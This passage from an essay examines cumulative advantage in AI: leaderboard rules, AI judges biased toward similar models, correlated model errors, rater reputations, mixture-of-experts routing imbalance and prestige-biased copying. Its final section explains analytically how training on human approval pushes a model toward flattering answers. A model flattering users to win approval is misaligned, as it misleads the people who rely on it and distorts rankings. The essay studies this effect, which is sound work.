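The advantage for leading models has become harder to measure. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules of April 30, 2026, makes each model's chance of appearing "typically uniform", but the operators may still show new or leading models more often. An undated and apparently newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the exception without naming which models benefit. Neither version gives the selection weights. Both still let each developer test several private variants with no fixed limit, although Singh and colleagues had asked for one. Both also allow up to 80 percent of comparisons to include an unreleased model. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

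Companies can now also pay for feedback. In September 2025, Arena launched a service that sells developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with its users, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. A rich company could therefore learn more from the public's votes than a poor one, even if their models appeared on Arena equally often.

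### How an AI judge's rankings train a model

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask an AI judge instead. One common method has four steps:

1. The model in training writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. The judge picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to reproduce the judge's choices.
4. The original model writes more answers, and training makes the kinds of answer with high scores more likely.

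Most reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena, as Bakshi and colleagues note. If r_w is the score of the answer the judge preferred and r_l the score of the other, training reduces

−log(1 / (1 + e^(r_l − r_w)))

If the preferred answer scores one point higher than its rival, its predicted chance of winning is 73 percent and the loss is 0.31. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the scores strongly in the opposite direction. Random errors by the judge partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but consistent ones do not. If a judge always prefers long answers, for example, the model learns to write them.

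Only a few models usually serve as judges. A judge has to notice mistakes that the model in training misses, which favours the strongest models available. Researchers also want to compare their results with earlier ones, so they have a reason to keep the same judge after better models come out. Singh and colleagues chose GPT-4o, as many others did at the time.

### Judges that favour their own students

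The same few models often serve as both teachers and judges. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on its own answers. The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 in both roles. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two base models on each set of answers. The three judges then compared the students in pairs on two tests, ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

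To measure favouritism between judges A and B, the researchers calculated

½ × [(W_AA − M_A)/M_A + (W_BB − M_B)/M_B]

W_AA is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and M_A is the average of the win rates that A and B give that student. W_BB and M_B are the corresponding values for judge B and its student. If each judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and the other judge's student 40 percent, M_A and M_B are both 50 percent and the score is 20 percent. The table gives the average across the two tests.

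| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If both judges favoured their own students equally, a score of 27.9 percent would mean that each judge gave its own student about 64 percent of the wins. That is enough to reverse the order of two similar models. The effect was larger for smaller students and grew with the share of a student's training data that came from the related teacher.

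The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama show that the two judges agreed about each other's students, but do not rule out bias. Two judges with similar preferences would agree even if both were biased against other judges' students. A high score does not prove that a judge is wrong either, because the main experiment had no human ratings to show which answers people preferred. GPT-4o and Gemini may favor different qualities in an answer and train their students to produce them.

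A popular model could gain from being both teacher and judge. A developer who trains on GPT-4o's answers and then asks GPT-4o to grade the result will see an inflated score and may choose the same teacher again. Li, Sun and colleagues did not test whether developers respond this way. Using a judge from a different model family would remove the simplest version of the problem.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

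A judge from another company may still share the student's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 open models on another set of questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected at random.

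Models would be expected to agree more often than if they chose answers at random, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often than other models, as did open models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures. Developers who choose several of the best models as judges may therefore get less variety than they expect.

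Kim and colleagues then used the strongest model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. When a stronger model correctly answered a question the judge had got wrong, the judge marked it as wrong, so stronger models were underrated.

For example, suppose a judge answers 80 percent of questions correctly and marks other models' answers correct when they match its own. A weaker model gets 60 percent right, all of them questions the judge also gets right. A stronger model gets 90 percent right, including everything the judge gets right. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time. The judge then scores the weaker model at 72 percent and the stronger one at 86 percent, shrinking a real gap of 30 points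 to 14. So when the best-known model is the judge, a lesser-known model that overtakes it will get less credit than it deserves.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether judges prefer models that resemble them. The researchers first measured how accurate and how similar 39 models were by having them answer thousands of difficult multiple-choice questions. The models then answered the same questions in their own words, and nine judges marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

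To measure similarity, the researchers used

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. Without correcting for it, any two good models would look alike because they both get most answers right. A κ of 0 means two models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

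Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 percent.

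Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, and the strong models improved more on tasks where the two differed more. This supports the assumption in Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues' innovation model that learners benefit from sources with different knowledge. But Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models were becoming more alike as the models improved.

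### Five judges are sometimes little better than one

A developer can ask several judges and follow the majority, but this works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each pick the better of two answers 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of them will be right

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

or 94 percent of the time. Now suppose that on half of the questions all five rely on the same habit and give the same verdict, which is still right 80 percent of the time. On the other half, they judge independently.

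| Overlap between the judges | Majority is right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.1% |
| Same verdict on half of the questions | 87% | 15% |
| Same verdict on every question | 80% | 20% |

With partial overlap, the panel loses about half its advantage over a single judge. Adding more judges of the same kind would not fix this, because even a huge panel could not get above 90 percent accuracy. Unanimous verdicts, which a developer would trust most, are wrong about one time in seven instead of one in 1,000. Training on these verdicts would teach the model the mistakes that all the judges share.

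Kim and colleagues' 60 percent figure doesn't show which row describes real judges, because it measures how often models choose the same wrong option, not how often they are wrong on the same question. To find out, a developer would have to compare the judges with people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a method that estimates a judge's errors from a small set of human votes, then corrects the judge's scores on the remaining comparisons. On Arena data, using human votes on 10 percent of the comparisons reduced the bias for all six models tested. The uncorrected scores sometimes put the models in the wrong order.

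### Human raters and their reputations

Human raters have reputations too. Crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk record how often employers approve a worker's tasks, and employers can limit a job to workers with an approval rate above a set level. This is harder on newcomers than on established workers who are just as good. Suppose that employers approve 97 percent of a worker's tasks in the long run and that a job requires a rate of 95 percent. After 20 tasks, the worker has a 12 percent chance of being below the required rate through bad luck. After 1,000 tasks, the chance is less than one in 1,000. A newcomer who falls below the required rate also has fewer chances to recover, like the good agents that lost all their links in Zhang and van der Schaar's model.

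A high score may also reveal little about ability. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a study of an online labour market (Filippas and colleagues, 2022) in which average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Once most workers have excellent scores, employers can no longer use scores to direct work and pay to the most able, and a single bad mark does more damage.

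Voters on Arena became harsher. Chen and colleagues studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers identified voters by IP address, so one recorded voter may have been several people. They controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, but not for the exact wording, which the data did not include.

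The most likely reason is that people had become used to better models. An old model's past success did not help it in these blind votes, which helps explain why a lead in AI can be so short. The change did not affect which model people preferred. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner stayed flat. Developers can therefore combine comparisons from different months more safely than they can combine verdicts on whether an answer is acceptable.

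Raters with better credentials may not always judge differently. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes of Arena's ordinary visitors agreed well with those of experts. But the visitors were judging answers to their own questions, and the result may not carry over to specialised work in which a layperson cannot tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one.

Relying on a few trusted workers can also make data less varied. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied three language datasets in which a small number of people had written most of the examples. Models performed better when the input included who had written each example, and they could learn to identify the most productive writers. They often did worse on examples by people whose work was not in the training data, so they had partly learned the writers' habits instead of the task.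 Geva and colleagues recommended that test examples come from people who had written none of the training data.

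## Whether the effect needs agents that seek recognition

Large inequalities can arise without a desire for recognition, as shown by a theory of how scientists choose what to read and by the way some language models are trained. This matters because Merton regarded recognition as the main reward in science, and his account is about people who want it. Base models, datasets and AI judges don't want anything, so if the Matthew effect depended on that desire, it might apply to AI companies but not to the models they make. Human motives still affect how fast an advantage grows and what limits it.

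### Readers who only want good work

*Academic superstars* (Heesen 2016) models researchers at a similar career stage, such as a group of postdocs. Each has published one paper and decides which of the others' papers to read. They ignore what their colleagues are reading, so, unlike in preferential attachment, a paper's popularity can't attract more readers. Heesen assumes that readers prefer one paper to another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and that they are very unlikely to read a huge number of papers.

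These assumptions are enough to produce extreme inequality. Suppose readers judge papers on their data and their theory, and a (2, 1) paper scores 2 for data and 1 for theory. Heesen proves that in a large enough community, with papers at every combination of scores, a (2, 2) paper has on average at least as many readers as a (2, 1) paper and a (1, 2) paper combined. Those two papers each have at least as many readers as a (1, 1) paper, so the (2, 2) paper has at least twice as many as the (1, 1) paper. Each further point on both scores at least doubles the number again, so a (5, 5) paper has on average at least 16 times as many readers as a (1, 1) paper. If readers also judge papers on a third measure, a (5, 5, 5) paper has at least 256 times as many as a (1, 1, 1) paper.

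Nobody in this model seeks recognition or pays attention to it. Attention still becomes concentrated, but without a Matthew effect, because the most widely read papers are also the best. Some studies of scientists assume that citations rise linearly with ability, then conclude that ability cannot explain the remaining differences. Heesen warns that this conclusion may be wrong because small differences in quality can produce very large differences in attention. Likewise, differences in quality could explain why Lambert and Brand found a much larger gap in adoption than in performance among open models. Usage figures are therefore even weaker evidence for the prediction that developers favour well-known sources over others of equal quality.

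Heesen assumes that readers know how good a paper is before they read it, which is plausible only within their own field. He suggests that reputation matters more later, when researchers from other fields notice the people who stood out and ignore the rest. This depends on readers being unable to judge the work themselves, but authors still don't need to want fame.

### When a name is evidence

Strevens (2006), in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, sees the effect as part of how scientists reward contributions. He argues that it allocates credit fairly, although scientists usually think it gives credit to the wrong people. As Heesen summarizes the argument, a famous author's name makes a paper more trustworthy, and the author earns extra credit for that contribution.

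The argument applies only partly to AI. A developer's name may give users some information about how carefully the developer tested a model, whether or not anyone cares about recognition. But giving credit to a set of weights achieves nothing, so credit can only act as a reward if it goes to the people or company behind the model.

A name is also good evidence only if past success predicts future success. Heesen shows how luck can weaken this link. Suppose that 5 percent of scientists are good and the rest are average. Each runs five experiments, and those whose experiments all succeed become stars. Each experiment has a 90 percent chance of success for good scientists and an 80 percent chance for average ones. About 59 percent of the good scientists and 33 percent of the average ones become stars. But average scientists are so much more common that only about 9 percent of the stars are good.

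Credit can also build up around a name without anyone deciding to reward it. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) gives the example of a well-known model of residential segregation named after the economist Thomas Schelling. James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, based on work he began twenty years earlier. Schelling later presented his ideas in an accessible book, and people came to associate the model with him. Biologists likewise speak of "Mayr's distinction" between two kinds of cause, even in a paper pointing out that someone else had drawn it decades before Ernst Mayr. People use the familiar name because others will understand it. An AI model's name could become a default in the same way, as developers copy it from one tutorial to the next.

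### Two equal experts inside one model

Mixture-of-experts models show cumulative advantage in a system with no motives at all. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This allows developers to add parameters without increasing computation in proportion. The output of this part of the model is

y = Σ_i G_i(x) E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is what expert i produces from input x, and G_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. The weight is zero for every expert the router doesn't choose, so only the chosen experts learn from that token.

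Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) explain in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* how a few experts can end up processing nearly all the inputs. The experts that the router selects more often train faster, so the router selects them even more. The paper notes that Eigen and colleagues had described the same problem in 2013. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers still usually settle on a small subset of experts unless developers do something to prevent it.

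A small calculation shows when a tiny lead grows. Suppose there are two equally good experts, A and B, and chance gives A 51 percent of the tokens in the first round. The router then sends tokens to A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = g × (A's last share − B's last share)

Here d is the difference between the router's scores for A and B, and g is how strongly extra training raises an expert's score.

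| Round | A's share if g = 1 | A's share if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 52% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 58% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 77% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 96% |

In this example, a small lead fades if g is below 2 and grows if it is above 2. At g=4, A's share settles at about 98 percent, but B would have reached that share if chance had given it the first 51 percent. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) uses a more careful two-expert model to study whether such feedback alone can produce sudden, lasting imbalance. The paper presents this feedback as a possible mechanism, since real training also depends on the data, random noise and many other parts of the model.

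The two experts start out equally good, but once A has had more training it is better, so its later popularity is cumulative advantage and not a Matthew effect. The example supports the predictions that being chosen can improve a source and that gaps can widen, and shows that neither requires a motive. It doesn't test whether AI systems favour famous sources, because the router has no measure of fame separate from what it has learned about the experts.

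The comparison also fits some AI sources better than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's weights change when the router chooses it, but a base model doesn't change when someone downloads it. A developer that uses feedback from a popular model to train the next one is a closer match.

### Making the router share the work

Shazeer and colleagues reduced the imbalance by adding penalties for uneven use to the quantity that training minimises. They tested this on a language model with 256 experts, four of which processed each input. Perplexity, the table's measure of quality, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better.

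| Strength of each of the two penalties | Busiest expert's load compared with the average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 times | 39.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.37 times | 35.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 times | 35.6 |
| 1 | 1.07 times | 35.7 |

An average expert processes 4/256 of the inputs, or about 1.6 percent. Without a penalty, the busiest expert processed about 28 percent. The model also performed much worse, presumably because many of the other experts had learned little.

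The researchers also started training with a router that scored all experts equally, and they added random noise to its choices so that every expert could be selected early on. Eigen and colleagues had instead set a strict limit on imbalance at the beginning of training.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes two remedies that developers use now. One is a penalty of the form

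λ × n × Σ_i f_i P_i

where n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives, P_i is the average probability the router gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two experts and λ at 1, an even split gives a penalty of 1, a 90 to 10 split gives 1.64, and sending everything to one expert gives 2.

The other remedy adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score before the router chooses. The training program slightly lowers the bias of experts that receive more tokens than average and raises the bias of those that receive fewer. This is the reverse of preferential attachment, because heavy use now makes an expert less likely to receive the next token. The remedy also avoids adding a second goal to the model's training.

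Forcing equal use can make a model worse. Suppose that 70 percent of the tokens are ordinary prose and 30 percent are computer code, and that one expert specialises in each. To balance the load, the router would have to send 20 percent of all tokens to the wrong expert. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model may need uneven specialisation even though the hardware runs best with an even load. According to *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026), a strong penalty can slow learning or limit the model's final quality. In Shazeer and colleagues' test, however, making the penalties 100 times stronger left perplexity unchanged. They tested only one model, which was small by today's standards, so the result may not apply to current models.

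These findings loosely support the prediction that too much concentration slows progress, although here the damage comes from untrained experts rather than a shortage of different approaches. The remedies are harder to apply to the AI industry because thousands of developers choose base models independently, whereas a single program controls the router. A site that lists models could show neglected ones more often, but it couldn't make developers use them.

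### Paying with deference or money

Among people, access to an expert often depends on the expert's goodwill. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue that humans evolved to identify successful individuals and copy them. Copying works better at close range, so learners also evolved to gain time with experts by flattering and deferring to them. Newcomers who can't yet judge skill can then start by copying whoever receives the most deference.

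Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, reviewed the evidence for this theory. Students working in groups of four gave more help to members they saw as experts, which fits the idea that people defer to experts in exchange for access to them. Among Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with better reputations as hunters had better aim, stronger bow pulls and more knowledge of animal calls, though not better eyesight. But written accounts of many societies offer little evidence that people prefer to copy prestigious people, perhaps because earlier anthropologists seldom looked for it.

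Access to an AI model depends on price, licence and terms of use, so people can't gain it through deference or by praising the developer. A human expert's admirers offer help and privileges that can support further success, but only a model's owner can gain from its popularity. This weakens the prediction that being chosen makes a source more capable or more likely to be chosen again.

Prices can also limit concentration, since the owner of a popular closed model can charge more, which leads some customers to choose cheaper ones. Terms that forbid using a model's answers to train competitors may push developers to train on the answers of less prominent models. Neither limit applies to an open model with a permissive licence, because it remains free to use and to train on however popular it becomes.

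Even without deference, download counts, likes and rankings show what is popular, but they are weaker signals of quality than deference is. Deference takes effort, and Jiménez and Mesoudi note that other people's behaviour towards an expert is harder to fake than the expert's own display of confidence. A download takes almost no effort, and automated programs make many of them. Developers may therefore follow the crowd as readily as other learners do while getting less reliable information from it.

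### A teacher that anyone can copy

Human experts have limited time. Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues point out that most ways of learning from prestigious people require a close relationship with them. Jiménez and Mesoudi add that when many people defer to the same expert, each has little chance of learning anything, so deferring to a less popular expert may be better.

This scarcity limits concentration even if everyone wants the same mentor. Suppose 90 students choose among three mentors with reputations of 4, 2 and 1, and the selection strength (γ) is 1.5. About 61 students would choose the first mentor. If each mentor can take only 30 students and everyone needs a place, each mentor will end up with 30. If the mentors are AI models that anyone can copy, all 61 can have their first choice.

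People also tend to start with teachers who are easy to reach. In Fijian villages, women learned which foods to avoid during pregnancy and breastfeeding mainly from older female relatives, and almost a quarter also reported learning from women known for their wisdom. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a theory in which learners start with family and friends, then turn to prestigious experts to improve. Among open models, a famous teacher model may cost no more to run than an obscure one of the same size, so developers have less reason to start with the obscure one.

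Copying therefore strengthens two of the predictions by removing a limit on how far gaps can widen and making it easier for a strong preference to narrow the range of approaches. It may concentrate learning on fewer teachers, but it can also reduce inequality among learners. A student turned away by a Nobel laureate has to find another mentor, while an unknown developer can use the same open model as a famous company.

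Some scarcity remains because large models need expensive chips to run and the owner of a closed model can restrict how much each customer uses it. These limits favour developers with more money, whatever their reputation.

### Reputations that outlast models

Scientific careers last for decades, which gives even a slowly growing advantage time to become large. If a scientist's lead over an equally able colleague grows by 10 percent a year, it will be about 17 times as large after 30 years. At the same rate, the lead of a model that is replaced by a better one after six months would grow by only about 5 percent. To match the scientist's gain, it would have to grow by about 61 percent a month. This is possible, since a popular model can gain users much faster than a scientist gains readers, but the growth would have to start almost immediately.

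In *Social Dynamics and the Evolution of Disciplines*, Wong and Rubin (2023) simulated scientists who write papers together and retire after 1,000 steps. When scientists with a higher reputation were more likely to be invited to join a paper, the gaps between scientists could not grow much, because each person could write only so many papers before retiring. When the authors' reputations also increased the credit that each new paper earned, credit became more unevenly divided among fields. They ran each version only ten times and gave one social group half as much credit as the other from the start, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how strong it is in real life.

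A model's short life also limits how much it can gain from being chosen more often. A larger advantage can build up only if the model's reputation helps the next model, most obviously through the developer's name. People may try a company's new release because they liked the last one. The prediction that gaps widen is therefore weaker for individual models than for the companies that make them. Even companies can lose their lead quickly, as the turnover among open models shows.

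A company's reputation for one product may extend to its other products. Henrich and Gil-White predict that prestigious people will be influential outside their own areas of expertise, because learners can't tell which habits made them successful. Someone who admires a hunter may copy his sleeping habits and magic charm as well as his tracking methods. A developer impressed by a company's chatbot may choose the same company's small search model without comparing alternatives. This strengthens the prediction that developers favour well-known sources over lesser-known ones of equal quality, but the bias would be towards the maker rather than a particular model.

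Past success is also a poorer guide when conditions change quickly. Jiménez and Mesoudi expect people to defer to their elders mainly in societies where useful knowledge changes slowly. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, good hunters still earned respect in a village where hunting was becoming less important, but influence in community disputes had come to depend on formal education and fluent Spanish instead of hunting skill. An AI company could similarly remain admired for a method its competitors have improved on, while developers choose other companies' models.

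### Separating skill from luck

Heesen argues that nobody can tell whether most scientific stars are competent or lucky. The obvious test would be to compare the next papers by stars and unknown scientists. But other scientists would have to judge those papers, and they tend to give stars more credit for equally good work. Because of this Matthew effect, the comparison wouldn't show whether a star's reputation is deserved.

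AI models are easier to test than scientists. With only five experiments per scientist, an 80 percent success rate is hard to distinguish from a 90 percent one. But a developer could give two models 1,000 independent problems and have a program check the answers. Each measured success rate would then have a standard error of about one percentage point, so a ten-point difference would be clear. The developer could also repeat the test with new problems, which would show whether a model had only been lucky.

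Automated testing weakens the prediction that developers favour the better-known source at equal quality, provided that the test measures what they need. Testing is less useful if the questions have leaked into the training data or if an AI judge shares the errors of the models it marks. Programs are also less useful for judging work such as strategic advice, which may have no agreed answer.

People may use reputation even when they have a reliable score. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues in which participants designed virtual arrowheads and could copy other people's designs. For two rounds, they could see how long others had looked at each design but not how well it performed. In the third round, they could also see the scores, and they relied on both kinds of information about equally, even though viewing times were unrelated to the scores.

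The participants may have kept using popularity because the first two rounds had taught them to, or because it is often useful in everyday life. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest repeating the experiment with scores available from the beginning. A similar experiment could give AI developers the results of a sound benchmark and randomly vary the download counts they see. If the counts still affected their choices, better testing alone would not remove the effect of reputation.

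### Recognition as an incentive

Recognition may encourage scientists to work harder or take on more ambitious projects. A model gets no such encouragement, so being chosen has one fewer way to improve its ability. But this difference may be small. Young Dutch scientists who narrowly won a grant showed no visible jump in publications or citations, so it is unclear how much recognition improves people's work.

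The desire for recognition may matter more for how scientists choose their projects. Rubin and Schneider discuss Strevens's theory about the rule that credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Scientists who want credit have a reason to avoid crowded projects, because each person on them has a smaller chance of being first.

Suppose that 100 scientists can choose between project A, with an 80 percent chance of success, and project B, with a 40 percent chance. For simplicity, assume that the projects succeed or fail independently, that their chances don't depend on how many people work on them, and that everyone on a successful project is equally likely to get the credit. Scientists who want credit will divide themselves so that each has about the same chance of getting it on either project, which puts about 67 on A and 33 on B. If they care only about joining the project most likely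 to succeed, all 100 will choose A. The community then has an 80 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 88 percent if it pursues both projects.

Competition for recognition can therefore protect variety. Rubin and Schneider caution that this benefit isn't guaranteed, because people credit the discoveries they hear about, and they are more likely to hear about those of well-connected scientists. In their model, well-connected scientists can accumulate prestige even if all scientists are equally skilled and nobody faces bias. This can also draw scientists away from the best division of work.

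AI companies still have a reason to look for neglected approaches, since they want customers and credit. But an AI agent that has to pick the best dataset has no such reason unless its instructions or training provide one. Many copies of the same agent may therefore make the same choice. This strengthens the prediction that a strong preference for reputation narrows the range of approaches. Developers could counteract this narrowing by rewarding agents for useful results that other agents haven't found.

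### Training a model to please

Post-training can make a model act as if it sought approval. When raters compare answers, they may prefer one that agrees with them or praises their ideas. The reward model then scores flattering answers higher, and training makes them more common, whether or not the model wants approval.

A slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its score will be higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Developers often add a penalty that discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and r_f and r_p are the scores of the flattering and plain answers, the best possible result for training is

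new odds of flattery = old odds × e^((r_f − r_p)/β)

With β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that originally gave each kind of answer half the time would give the flattering kind 88 percent of the time.

In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, learners flatter experts to gain access to them. Here the roles are reversed, and the model flatters the people who consult it for its knowledge. If people vote for flattering answers, a model may rise in a ranking without being more accurate, and hiding its name will not correct the error. If its developer then uses the extra attention to train a successor, the advantage gained by flattery could carry over to the new model. That would strengthen the prediction that being chosen makes a source more likely to be chosen again.

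Training on approval could also affect which sources an AI agent recommends. A rater judging two suggested datasets may feel safer approving the one they have heard of. If many raters do this, the agent will learn to recommend familiar datasets even when it has no information about their quality. Researchers could test this by showing raters identical recommendations with the dataset names switched. They could then train one agent on those ratings and another on ratings made without names, and compare how often each recommends well-known datasets.
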